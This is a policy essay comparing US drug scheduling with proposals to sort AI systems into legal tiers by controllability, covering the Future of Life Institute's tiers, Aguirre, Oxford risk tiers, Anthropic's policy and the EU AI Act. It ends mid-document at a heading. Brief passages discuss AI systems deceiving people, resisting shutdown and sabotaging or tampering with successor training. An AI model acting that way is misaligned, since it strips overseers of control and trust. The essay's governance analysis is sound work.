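# Lessons from drug scheduling for classifying AI systems by controllability

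## How drug control schedules work

A drug schedule is a legal list of substances that carry the same controls and penalties. The United States has five, which Congress created in the Controlled Substances Act (CSA) of 1970 and numbered from I, the strictest, to V. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, proposed that governments sort AI systems into legal tiers of rising risk, "akin to the five-tier U.S. classification of drugs". The institute makes the comparison in passing and does not discuss how the drug system has performed. That system is more than fifty years old, which is long enough to examine what the classification has done and how well officials have sorted substances with it.

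Before 1970, separate federal laws covered different kinds of drugs. The Harrison Narcotics Tax Act of 1914 put the legal trade in narcotics under federal oversight, and over the following decades Congress extended control to marijuana, depressants, stimulants and hallucinogens. The Controlled Substances Act (CSA) replaced nearly all of these laws with a single framework. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Controlled Substances Act (CSA)* (2025), lawmakers weighed the medical need for many of these drugs against the serious harm caused by their misuse. The Act does not cover most drugs. It explicitly excludes alcohol and tobacco, and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which runs the system, estimated in 2010 that only 10 to 11 percent of US prescriptions were for controlled substances.

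### The five schedules

Officials must generally make three findings about a substance before they can place it in a schedule. The first is its abuse potential, meaning how likely people are to take it in harmful or non-medical ways. The second is whether it has a "currently accepted medical use" in the United States, a phrase the CSA does not define. The third is its safety under medical supervision for Schedule I, or its risk of dependence for the other four schedules. The table summarizes the findings from the U.S. Code's *Authority To Control; Standards and Schedules* (2024), the codified text of the Act's scheduling provisions.

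| Schedule | Abuse potential | Accepted medical use in the US | Safety or dependence | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | None | No accepted safety for use under medical supervision | Heroin, LSD |
| II | High | Yes, or yes with severe restrictions | Abuse may lead to severe psychological or physical dependence | Fentanyl, methadone, cocaine |
| III | Less than in I and II | Yes | Moderate or low physical dependence, or high psychological dependence | Anabolic steroids; medicines that combine limited doses of codeine with other active ingredients |
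| IV | Low relative to III | Yes | Limited dependence relative to III | Phenobarbital, meprobamate |
| V | Low relative to IV | Yes | Limited dependence relative to IV | Preparations with at most 200 mg of codeine per 100 ml |

The statute defines Schedules III, IV and V by comparison with the schedules above them, without a unit or numerical cut-off for abuse potential. An official who places a new drug is therefore ranking it against drugs already on the lists. Schedules I and II share the same finding on abuse and differ mainly on medical use. Cocaine is in Schedule II because it has an accepted medical use.

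The five schedules are also very unevenly spaced. Lawrence and Pozen (2026), in *Drug Scheduling as Institutional Design*, a law review article critical of the CSA, count three models of control. Schedule I is a ban with a narrow exception for research. Schedules II to V allow medical use, with doctors controlling access. Unscheduled substances such as caffeine trade on an open market with no role for DEA. Moving a drug from Schedule II to I ends its use as a medicine, while moving it from II to III lifts the cap on its production and the ban on refills.

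### What follows from placement

A drug's schedule determines nearly all of the duties and penalties that apply to it under the Act. The official who classifies a drug chooses from what Lawrence and Pozen call "a preset regulatory menu designed by Congress". DEA has asserted some authority to tailor controls to particular substances, but it cannot add a sixth schedule or grant exceptions that the Act does not authorize, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Scheduling of Controlled Substances* (2025) notes.

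The first duty of anyone who makes, distributes or dispenses a controlled substance is to register with DEA, though some people, including patients, are exempt. The aim is a closed system, in which some registered person is accountable for every dose until it reaches a patient or is destroyed. Manufacturers and distributors renew every year, while doctors, hospitals and pharmacies can hold a registration for up to three years. The Justice Department's inspector general (DOJ OIG) gives the fee for medical practitioners as $888 for three years. The government can register a manufacturer of Schedule I or II substances only if it finds that the registration is consistent with the public interest, but it must register a manufacturer of Schedule III to V substances unless it finds that the registration is inconsistent with it.

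Registrants must then take an inventory every two years and record everything they make, receive, sell or dispose of. They may transfer Schedule I and II substances to each other only on a written order, with a copy to DEA. They must also report orders of unusual size or frequency. Stricter schedules require more physical security, and the requirements also depend on the type of business. A doctor needs a locked cabinet, whereas a manufacturer of Schedule I or II drugs needs a safe, steel cabinet or vault that meets set specifications.

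DEA also caps how much of each Schedule I and II substance the country may produce in a year and divides the total among manufacturers. It set the current caps in *Established Aggregate Production Quotas for Schedule I and II Controlled Substances* (2026). The caps are meant to keep surplus stock out of the illicit market. The agency can adjust a quota during the year, as it did in 2020 when the COVID-19 pandemic raised demand for certain drugs.

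Prescription rules govern the last step, from pharmacy to patient. Doctors cannot prescribe Schedule I substances, and pharmacists may not refill a Schedule II prescription. Schedules III and IV also require a prescription. For Schedule V, the Act requires only that drugs be distributed for a medical purpose, although other laws usually add a prescription requirement. Within these limits, individual doctors decide who gets the drugs. Lawrence and Pozen consider this a weakness in the design because much of the harm since 1970 has come through legal medical supply; the opioid crisis began with prescription painkillers.

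Criminal penalties enforce these controls. Simple possession without authorization can bring a fine of at least $1,000 and up to a year in prison. Distributing large quantities of certain drugs carries ten years to life in prison, with fines of up to $10 million for a person and $50 million for an organization. These drugs include heroin and LSD from Schedule I and cocaine and methamphetamine from Schedule II, so the most severe penalties depend more on the drug and its quantity than on its schedule. The Supreme Court held in 1975 that prosecutors can charge a registered doctor as a trafficker for conduct outside the usual course of professional practice, and in 2022 that they must prove the doctor knew or intended that the conduct was unauthorized.

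### Who decides, and by what route

Congress wrote the original lists and can change them at any time. The CSA also gives the Attorney General power to change them, which the Attorney General has delegated to DEA, an agency inside the Justice Department, since DEA's creation in 1973. Before DEA starts a rulemaking to control a drug, it must ask the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) for a scientific and medical evaluation and a recommendation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) leads that work within HHS, with the agreement of the National Institute on Drug Abuse. HHS's conclusions on scientific and medical matters bind DEA, and if HHS recommends against control, DEA may not schedule the drug.

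A substance can enter a schedule by four routes. The first is a full rulemaking, in which DEA obtains the HHS evaluation, weighs eight factors listed in the statute, publishes a proposal, takes comments, offers a hearing and issues a final rule that courts can review. The second is a temporary order, which DEA can issue after 30 days' notice if it finds an imminent hazard to public safety. The order puts the substance in Schedule I for up to two years, or up to three if a full rulemaking is under way. The third is an international convention that requires the government to control a substance, in some cases without making the usual findings. The fourth is an act of Congress, which can schedule any substance immediately and without scientific findings.

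Most scheduling changes since 1970 have come through DEA rulemaking. The other routes handle cases that rulemaking suits poorly. A temporary order is faster, but DEA can use it only to place a drug in Schedule I, not in a milder schedule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Temporary Control of 7-Hydroxymitragynine (7-OH) and Related Substances* (2026). Legislation can cover groups of chemicals too large for anyone to evaluate one by one. Congress used the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) to place a class of thousands of fentanyl-related substances permanently in Schedule I.

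### From request to final rule: five designer benzodiazepines

Benzodiazepines, such as diazepam (Valium) and alprazolam (Xanax), are sedatives that doctors prescribe for anxiety and insomnia. Around 2020, governments were dealing with close chemical relatives of these drugs that no US regulator had approved. DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026), a final rule in the Federal Register, covers five of them: clonazolam, diclazepam, etizolam, flualprazolam and flubromazolam. Their scheduling involved three of the four routes.

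The process began in March 2020, when the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs voted to add etizolam and flualprazolam to Schedule IV of the 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances. It added the other three the following year. The convention numbers its schedules separately from US law, and its Schedule IV is the least restrictive. As a party to the convention, the United States had to impose controls of some kind. In March 2022, DEA asked HHS to evaluate all five drugs.

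While HHS worked, DEA used its emergency power. According to the notice of intent in the Federal Register, HHS had no objection, and DEA had to consider only three of the eight factors: the history and current pattern of abuse, its scope and significance, and the risk to public health. DEA's order, *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2023), put the five drugs in Schedule I on July 26, 2023, the day it was published. In its announcement, *Five Synthetic Benzodiazepine Drugs Deemed Imminent Hazard to Public Safety*, DEA cited 12,499 US overdose deaths involving benzodiazepines between 2019 and 2021. That figure covers all benzodiazepines, including prescription ones, so it doesn't measure how many deaths these five caused.

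The temporary order was due to lapse on July 26, 2025. HHS recommended Schedule I in an evaluation sent on June 18, which was 39 months after the request. On July 25, DEA published both its proposal for permanent control and a one-year extension of the temporary order, which the CSA allows only while a permanent proceeding is pending. The public had a month to respond. Nobody requested a hearing. Of the 19 comments, five were in favor, six were against, two asked for a different schedule and six took no clear side. The final rule appeared on March 2, 2026 and took effect on April 1, just over four years after the request to HHS. The scientific review took more than three of those years, and the temporary order kept the drugs under control until the final rule took effect.

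DEA based its finding of high abuse potential on the five drugs' similarity to classical benzodiazepines, on laboratory and behavioral studies, and on patterns of abuse and adverse outcomes. The other two findings, on medical use and safety, rested largely on missing evidence. FDA had approved none of the five, and no company had applied for approval. Doctors in other countries do prescribe etizolam, as four commenters pointed out, but HHS judged the few published clinical studies too weak to establish safety or efficacy. The drugs' safety under medical supervision was undetermined because nobody had investigated them as new drugs in the United States. Diazepam and alprazolam, which act on the brain in much the same way, are in Schedule IV because they have an accepted medical use.

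The rule made permanent the duties that had applied since 2023. Anyone holding the drugs without a Schedule I registration had to surrender them or transfer them to someone with one. Two of the opposing commenters worried about research, and DEA answered that Schedule I does not forbid it, but scientists must seek the agency's permission to study the drugs.

### Terms from AI

Applying drug scheduling to AI requires a few terms. A model is the trained core of an AI system, a very large set of numbers (parameters, or weights) that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training adjusts those numbers using large amounts of data, and training compute is the amount of calculation this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A law can apply to models whose training compute exceeds a set amount, called a compute threshold; the Future of Life Institute would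 set one at 10²⁷ FLOP. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, with little human direction. The developer trains a model and the deployer uses it in a product or service, though one company often does both. Some developers release open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify, and a developer has no practical way to recall the copies. In the proposals that follow, a tier is the counterpart of a drug schedule and means a legal category of AI systems that all carry the same duties. Controllability, which takes the place of abuse potential, is how reliably the people responsible for a system can direct, limit, correct and stop it.

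## Proposals to sort AI systems into tiers by difficulty of control

The closest thing to a drug schedule for AI is the Future of Life Institute's proposal *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (February 2025). The institute modeled it on both the drug schedules and the "AI Safety Levels" of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. The proposal would place every AI system in one of five risk tiers, which would determine what the developer must do before training the system and before releasing it. The numbering runs in the opposite direction from the drug schedules, so systems in Tier 0 would carry no duties and systems in Tier 4 would be banned.

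### Counting three properties

AGI usually stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The institute suggests reading the letters as "Autonomous General Intelligence" and treats autonomy, generality and intelligence as separate properties. A system is either strong or weak in each, and its tier is the number in which it is strong, from zero to three.

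| Property | A system is strong in it if | Strong | Not strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | It can perform many-step tasks or take complex real-world actions without significant human oversight or intervention | Autonomous vehicles and robots; financial trading bots | GPT-4; image classifiers |
| Generality | It has a wide scope of application, performs tasks for which nobody specifically trained it, and has a significant ability to learn new ones | GPT-4; MuZero | AlphaFold; autonomous vehicles; image generators |
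| Intelligence | It matches human experts on the tasks it does best and, if it is a general model, across a broad range of tasks | AlphaFold; MuZero; o3 | GPT-4; Siri |

GPT-4 and o3 are language models from OpenAI. Google DeepMind made MuZero, which taught itself to play chess, Go and video games, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

The institute placed AlphaFold in Tier 1 because it is neither general nor autonomous, although it is better than any human at its one task. It also placed GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, in Tier 1 because the model could attempt almost any text task but reasoned poorly and made many mistakes. It placed o3, which was new at the time, in Tier 2 because it was general and could answer science questions at PhD level.

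A system enters Tier 4, regardless of the count, if it uses more than a set amount of computation in either training or inference (running the trained model to produce outputs).

| Tier | What puts a system there | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | No duties | No duties |
| 1 | Strong in one | No duties | Safety audits, including red-teaming, by national authorities wherever people can use the system |
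| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with the developer's national authority | Approval, by national authorities wherever people can use the system, of a company assessment that keeps the risk of major harm below an authorized level |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan by the developer's national authority | Certification, by the same authorities as in Tier 2, of a formal verification that the system meets its specifications |
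| 4 | More than 10²⁷ FLOP for training, or more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second for inference | Ban until an international agreement lifts the cap | Ban until an international agreement lifts the cap |

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its failures, either from the outside or with access to its internals. The Tier 2 requirement follows the practice in nuclear power, where a company must quantify the yearly risk of a meltdown and government experts must approve the study. Tier 3 is much stricter and requires formal verification, which is a mathematical proof, checked by computer, that a system meets a stated specification. The specification would cover cybersecurity, controllability, robustness to malicious use and a kill switch that nobody can remove, and the developer would have to prove that the system will never resist being turned off. The institute expects that AI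 tools will soon write code that people can verify in this way, replacing neural networks, which people cannot.

Sorting systems with three yes-or-no questions is quick but produces some odd results. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is strong in intelligence for the same reason as AlphaFold, so it would need safety audits in every country where people use it. By the institute's own examples, MuZero is strong in both generality and intelligence, which puts a game-playing program in Tier 2 with o3. GPT-4 is a tier lower because it is strong only in generality, yet few people would expect it to be easier to control than MuZero. The count weights every property equally and ignores a system's purpose and what it can access. The institute also does not name a body that would decide whether a system is strong or weak.

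### Placing a software agent of late 2026

In late 2026, AI agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled engineer a full day. An agent asked to add a feature to a company's billing software, for example, reads the existing code, plans and writes the change, runs the tests, fixes what fails and returns the result. AI developers rely on such agents in-house. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic's researchers were using an unreleased model to write software and automate engineering.

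The agent is strong in autonomy because it completes a long chain of steps without intervention. Its placement would stay the same even if its owner required a person to approve every change, because the definition concerns what the system can do without oversight.

Whether the agent is general is more open to dispute. It runs on a general-purpose language model, and GPT-4 already met the definition. The developer could reply that it sells a coding product as narrow as a self-driving car, which the institute lists as not general. An authority that accepted this reply would put the agent in Tier 2. The reply is fairly weak, though, if the same model also drafts contracts and answers biology questions for other customers. The institute does not say whether to classify the model or the product. Drug law has an explicit rule for such cases, under which a codeine medicine can fall in Schedule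 III or Schedule V depending on the dose and the other ingredients.

o3 already qualified on intelligence in early 2025, and the models behind today's agents are well ahead of it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI is "surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain".

With all three properties strong, the agent is in Tier 3. Its developer would have needed a government to approve a safety plan before training started and, in every country where customers use the agent, would now need a certified proof that it can be controlled. If the training took more than 10²⁷ FLOP, the agent would be in Tier 4 and illegal to train or deploy.

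The institute reserved Tier 3 for AGI, which it describes as able to deceive people, make long-term plans and pursue goals that by default include self-preservation. Even a billing-software agent meets the definitions, as do the leading agents of every major developer, so the scheme cannot separate a well-controlled agent from a badly controlled one. The deployment duties apply wherever people can use a system, but the institute does not say whether that includes a developer's own offices. Under the Controlled Substances Act, by contrast, a manufacturer must register even if its product never leaves the building.

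### The 2023 framework and "Keep the Future Human"

The Future of Life Institute had drawn up a similar table in 2023, with four levels, ASL-1 to ASL-4. It based the first three on Anthropic's levels and sorted systems mainly by how much harm they could do. ASL-1 covered systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a program that only plays chess. ASL-2 covered systems with early signs of dangerous capabilities, such as giving bioweapon instructions too unreliable to be useful. ASL-3 covered systems that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed low-level autonomy, and it also had a compute trigger of 10²⁶ FLOP. ASL-4 covered systems that could enable AGI and had a trigger of 10²⁷ FLOP.

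Over the next two years, the institute replaced the question about harm with the count of properties, so the chess program went from no duties to mandatory audits. Under the 2023 proposal, an international agency would have approved and certified systems at the top level. Under the 2025 version, national authorities would do this. The threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP stayed the same, but it would now trigger a ban instead of a requirement for approval.

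The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, makes the fullest argument for the count in his book-length essay *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). He posted a first version in November 2023, and the full text appeared a month after the institute's scheme. Aguirre wants governments to "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence, but by different means. For superintelligence, he proposes hard caps on computation that only a few companies would ever reach. No existing system had been trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP when he wrote. A limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second corresponds to about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, by the rough conversion in the chapter *How to not build AGI*.

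For systems below the caps, Aguirre argues that the gravest risks come from the combination of high autonomy, great generality and very high capability. If one of the three is missing, people keep some control over the system. A capable, general model that is passive does little without a person directing it, and a self-driving car cannot do much except drive. For systems that combine all three, Aguirre proposes tiered licensing and strict liability. Under strict liability, developers would pay for harm their systems cause even if nobody can show that they were careless. They could avoid it by showing that a system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Aguirre regards liability as the faster remedy because legislators could clarify it before any agency has written detailed standards.

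The tier table in *Keep the Future Human*'s *Appendixes* is nearly the same as the institute's, but two differences affect which tier a system falls into and how its developer can comply. Aguirre counts a system as autonomous if it "can easily be made to perform" long tasks alone, so a developer could not avoid Tier 3 by shipping a model without the software that turns it into an agent. He also replaces the formal proof in Tier 3 with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk stays below a set bound. An authority could accept a safety case for a neural network that nobody can verify mathematically, so the billing agent could more plausibly reach the market under this version.

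Aguirre writes in *Keep the Future Human* that it is difficult to draw hard lines around AGI, and that some narrow systems belong in a higher tier than a count of their properties would give them. His example is an expert virology system, which would be dangerous even if it were passive. He would not exempt open-weight models, and would assess any widely available model on the assumption that users will remove whatever safeguards they can.

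### Tiers set by expected harm

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, June 2025) defines tiers on a different basis, expected harm, which combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. The paper draws on a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative convened. In a hypothetical example, society might accept an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one, but reject a 95% chance of the first and a 5% chance of the second. The experts did not settle where the lines should go, and thought that governments and the public should decide this, not companies.

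Developers would classify a system repeatedly over its life. Before training, they would forecast its capabilities from the planned compute, data and design. They would test it at checkpoints during training and again afterwards, and they would reassess it after release if, for example, someone discovered a new way around its safeguards. Because every measurement has some error, the tiers would include safety buffers to avoid placing borderline systems too low. The buffers would be wider where measurement is poor and in the higher tiers, where a mistake would do more harm.

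Safeguards can move a system down a tier in this scheme. A developer might estimate how much each safeguard costs and how much it reduces the risk, then choose a combination that brings the total risk to an acceptable level, or a regulator could mandate particular safeguards for each tier. Under the institute's count, an agent with the three properties stays in Tier 3 even if it is well guarded, because safeguards don't remove those properties. The Oxford approach would probably put the billing agent in a low tier if it worked on a sealed copy of the code, and in a higher one if it held the passwords to a power grid.

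The approach is weakest on loss of control. Caputo and colleagues think numerical estimates suit cyberattacks, where companies already report incidents and small harms will probably come before large ones. But they write that the severity of loss of control is hard to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so much. When numerical estimates are not workable, they recommend basing tiers on representative scenarios, or on capability if scenarios are not workable either. For the risk that matters most to a control-based classification, their method may therefore end up close to the capability tests they hoped to improve on.

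A recent draft bill also uses harm as the criterion. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes the confidential bill, in which Anthropic proposed letting the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. These thresholds are clear, but someone would still have to predict the harm before it happened.

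### Tiers set by dangerous capability

Anthropic had stopped using its safety levels to classify models by the time the institute cited them as a precedent. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), an AI Safety Level could describe either a model or a set of safeguards in the first version, from September 2023. In October 2024 the company restricted the term to safeguards, so that it could match protections to specific capabilities "rather than broad model categories". In March 2025 it gave a further reason for avoiding a series of levels, which was that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

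The July 2026 version uses the levels only to describe safeguards already in place. For future models it lists four thresholds, and crossing one calls for a strong argument that the risk is under control. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. One is crossed if a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and the other if a model can replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop new ones. A third covers automated research. Anthropic would consider it crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubled, plausibly because of automation.

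The remaining threshold concerns control and covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for pursuing goals on their own and for subterfuge. The concern is that such a system could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to models widely used inside AI companies, since those models could tamper with the training of their successors. Whether a system meets the threshold depends on where it works as well as what it can do, so the same agent could fall below it at a billing company and above it at an AI developer.

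Anthropic has also moved away from the institute's treatment of autonomy. Under its first policy, a model that could replicate and adapt on its own automatically required stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company made this ability a checkpoint that prompts more testing instead, because it had concluded that this level of autonomy did not by itself call for stronger safeguards.

The whole policy is voluntary. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are stricter in places than its own plans, and it says it cannot commit to following them alone because developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. The institute gives a similar reason for wanting law instead of promises. Companies sometimes hold back voluntarily. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported such a pause on November 30, though Anthropic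 can end it at any time. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research group, counts eleven other companies with similar frameworks and notes that laws in California, New York and the EU have drawn on them.

### The EU's systemic-risk category

The European Union already has a legal tier for the most capable models. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), the EU regulates most AI systems by the risk they pose, but general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, by their capabilities. General-purpose models fall into two groups, those with "systemic risk" and those without, and the first group carries extra duties.

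The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* sets out two ways a model can enter the category. The first is to have "high impact capabilities" as measured by suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundredth of the institute's cap. The second is for the European Commission to decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

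The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* lists broad criteria for a Commission decision, including the size and quality of the training data, the number of users, the tools a model can use and its level of autonomy. Under Annex XIII of the Act, a model is also presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the Union. For models that drive agents, the AI Act Service Desk advises that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive". The model behind the billing agent would therefore fall in the category if it exceeded the compute figure, and the Commission could designate it even if it did not.

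The Commission must also amend the compute threshold and add benchmarks when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make this necessary. It can do so by delegated act, a form of regulation that doesn't require a new law. Congress gave the DEA a comparable power over the drug schedules. The EU rules have been enforceable since August 2, 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

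### Measures of control and proxies for it

None of these schemes measures controllability directly. The Future of Life Institute's scheme comes closest in its aims, since it describes Tiers 0 to 3 as "progressively more difficult to control". But it offers no test of that claim, and two of its three properties concern what a system can do, not whether people can stop it. Once a system has enough of these properties to be in Tier 3, its developer has to prove that it is controllable, but the proof doesn't move the system to a lower tier.

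Compute is only a distant proxy for controllability. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre calls it "a proxy for capability, which is then a proxy for risk". Expected harm doesn't measure controllability either, because an obedient model that helps a terrorist can do enormous damage while remaining entirely under its user's control. The EU category mixes capability with reach, and autonomy is only one of its criteria. The number of users shows how many people a failure would affect, but not how likely the failure is. Anthropic's sabotage threshold comes closest to measuring control, because it considers access, reliance and the capacity for subterfuge, and because a developer whose model crosses it must show that monitoring works or that the model has no tendency to deceive. However, it is a single threshold and does not rank the systems beyond it.

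A proxy can be good enough for law. The DEA, for example, inferred the abuse potential of five designer benzodiazepines partly from their similarity to older drugs, which scientists had studied for decades. Proxies are also practical for AI, because a government that wants to approve a model before training has no model to test and must rely on planned compute and forecasts of capability. But the institute's proxy lacks evidence that systems with a higher count are harder to control.

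There is also reason to doubt that the relationship is close. Amodei argues that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well people can examine its inner workings, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. If he is right, two agents with identical abilities could differ greatly in controllability. The institute would reply that nobody knows how to control AGI by any method, so careful training should not earn a lower tier. That reply is more convincing for a system far beyond human ability than for the billing agent, though both are in the same tier.

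### Six premises

The institute never states an argument for copying drug scheduling. Such an argument would need at least six premises. The first five concern whether governments could classify AI systems this way, and the sixth concerns whether they should.

1. AI systems differ in control difficulty in a way that allows a ranking. This could fail if controllability has several parts that do not move together. One system might be easy to stop but hard to correct, and another the reverse, and then there would be no single order to divide into tiers. Anthropic's remark about discrete levels suggests a similar problem for capabilities.

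2. Evaluators can measure a system's rank before it does harm. Drug officials often have overdose deaths and police seizures to go on. Governments that license training would have to act with much less. Even with a finished model to test, the task is hard: Anthropic (2026) wrote of its model Claude Opus 4.6 that ruling out its threshold for automated research was becoming more difficult and required more subjective judgment than it would like.

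3. A competent body can apply the ranking, and those with the power to decide will follow it. US drug law divides these roles between the health department and DEA. The EU has a scientific panel that can raise an alert, but the Commission makes the decision. The institute would rely on national authorities in every country where people use a system, and those authorities could disagree about the same model.

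4. Officials correct wrong placements. Any classification will contain mistakes, so it matters how long they last and who can reopen a case. A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a systemic-risk designation. The institute describes no procedure for moving a system between tiers.

5. The categories keep up with new systems. Chemists can alter a molecule to escape a drug list, and AI developers can reach an old level of capability with less compute. The EU's duty to amend its threshold is one response. Aguirre proposes another in *Keep the Future Human*, an international agency that could lower the compute cap as algorithms improve or raise it if developers can prove that their systems are safe.

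6. Restricting the top tier does more good than harm. The institute argues that narrower tools can deliver almost all of AI's benefits, and that uncontrollable AGI would endanger the country that built it more than any rival. Amodei supports slowing down, but he considers a halt infeasible and also undesirable, because it would delay large benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. The institute's count has no equivalent of accepted medical use, so a system's usefulness has no effect on its tier.

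## Abuse potential: the criterion and how it is measured

Sorting AI systems by how hard they are to control assumes that they can be ranked and that evaluators can determine a system's rank before it does harm. Drug law rests on the same assumptions about abuse potential. Scientists have good tests of whether a new drug resembles a known one, but neither Congress nor the agencies have defined what "potential for abuse" means.

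### A threshold without a scale

The CSA uses abuse potential twice. A drug must have some potential for abuse before DEA can control it at all, and its potential relative to other drugs then helps to determine its schedule. Kreit (2026), in *How Marijuana Rescheduling Could Transform the Controlled Substances Act*, traces the threshold to a law of 1965 that covered stimulants, depressants and hallucinogens. A regulation under that law gave four ways for a drug to qualify, and DEA still relies on them:

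- People take the drug in amounts that endanger their own health or the safety of others.
- Significant quantities leak out of legitimate supply.
- People take it on their own initiative instead of on medical advice.
- It is a new drug that acts so much like a listed one that the same abuse is likely.

Courts held that isolated or occasional misuse was not enough.

The 1965 law had a single category, so officials only had to decide whether a drug belonged in it. The CSA replaced this with four levels of abuse potential, with Schedules I and II sharing the highest, but gave no method for telling the levels apart. In 1975 a former DEA lawyer named Vodra, the main drafter of the agency's regulations, listed questions that Congress had left open, such as whether damage to the body is more serious than psychological harm, and whether a truck driver who takes stimulants for work is misusing them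 less seriously than a teenager who takes drugs at weekends. According to Kreit, DEA has never tried to answer such questions or explained what separates one level from the next. The agency holds that abuse potential has many dimensions and that no single test captures them all.

### The eight factors

Before DEA permanently schedules a drug, DEA and HHS each assess it against eight statutory factors. The table lists the kinds of evidence usually relevant to each factor.

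| Factor | Typical evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Actual or relative potential for abuse | Animal and human abuse studies; reports of misuse and diversion; similarity to controlled drugs |
| 2. Pharmacological effects | Tests of which brain receptors the drug acts on; effects in animals and people |
| 3. Current scientific knowledge about the drug | Chemistry; how the body absorbs and breaks it down; research on medical uses |
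| 4. History and current pattern of abuse | Surveys; police seizures; case reports; admissions to drug treatment |
| 5. Scope, duration and significance of abuse | Trends in the same data; numbers of users; geographic spread |
| 6. Risk to public health | Overdose deaths; emergency visits; calls to poison centers; impaired driving |
| 7. Psychological or physical dependence | Withdrawal symptoms after repeated dosing; tolerance; compulsive use |
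| 8. Whether it is an immediate precursor of a controlled substance | Chemical routes by which makers turn it into a controlled drug |

The statute does not assign weights to the factors. Abuse potential is both the first factor and one of the findings that the factors are meant to support, so the test is partly circular. Lawyers also disagree about whether abuse potential is a scientific matter. *Separation of Drug Scheduling Powers* (Marks, 2025) cites a reading of the CSA under which abuse potential, patterns of abuse and the significance of abuse are nonscientific factors.

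Much of this evidence exists only after people have started misusing a drug. A medicine not yet on the market has no seizures or overdose deaths to count, so officials depend on laboratory tests and clinical trials.

### How laboratories test for abuse

Self-administration experiments test whether an animal will work to get a drug. A researcher connects a pump to a vein of a rat or monkey through a thin tube. The animal learns that pressing a lever delivers a dose of a known drug, such as cocaine. Once the pressing is steady, the researcher replaces the known drug with salt water, and the pressing normally dies away. The researcher then offers the drug being tested at several doses. If the animal presses clearly more for this drug than for salt water, the drug is reinforcing, meaning that it encourages the behavior that delivered it. To measure how reinforcing it is, the researcher can raise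 the number of presses needed for each dose until the animal gives up.

How hard animals will work for a drug is a good measure of abuse potential for stimulants and opioids but a poor one for LSD, which animals do not reliably choose to take. LSD is nevertheless in Schedule I, although a ranking based on this measure would put it far lower.

Drug discrimination experiments test whether a new drug feels like a known one. A hungry rat gets food for pressing the left lever after an injection of a known drug, such as diazepam, and for pressing the right lever after an injection of salt water. After weeks of training, its choice of lever reliably shows which injection it has had. The researcher then injects the new drug. If the rat makes about 80% or more of its presses on the diazepam lever, researchers usually conclude that the two drugs have similar effects. This result alone does not show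 that anyone would want to take the new drug, since rats can also learn to recognize drugs that people rarely abuse.

For human studies, researchers recruit people who have used similar drugs for pleasure but are not dependent on them. The volunteers first try a known drug and a placebo without being told which is which, and anyone who cannot tell them apart leaves the study. The others take the placebo, the known drug and several doses of the new drug on separate days, in random order. Neither the volunteers nor the staff know what is being given each day. For a few hours after each dose, the volunteers rate "drug liking" on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 means they neither like nor dislike the effect. Researchers then compare the peak scores. The study counts as valid only if the volunteers like the known drug more than the placebo.

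The sleeping pill suvorexant shows how useful this can be. FDA approved it in 2014 as the first drug to block orexin, a brain chemical that keeps people awake. Officials had no record of street use and no older drug with the same mechanism, but they could compare its effects with those of zolpidem (Ambien), a familiar sedative in Schedule IV. Suvorexant's US label describes a study in which 36 recreational drug users liked the two drugs about equally. DEA put suvorexant in Schedule IV before pharmacies began to sell it.

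Drugs that users like about equally can still be in different schedules. According to the label for pregabalin, a medicine for nerve pain and seizures, 15 recreational users of sedatives liked a large dose of it about as much as diazepam. Clinician's Brief, a veterinary publication, lists diazepam in Schedule IV and pregabalin in Schedule V. Human studies are also small, and researchers can rarely run them on street drugs that have not been shown to be safe.

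### Placing a drug by its likeness to others

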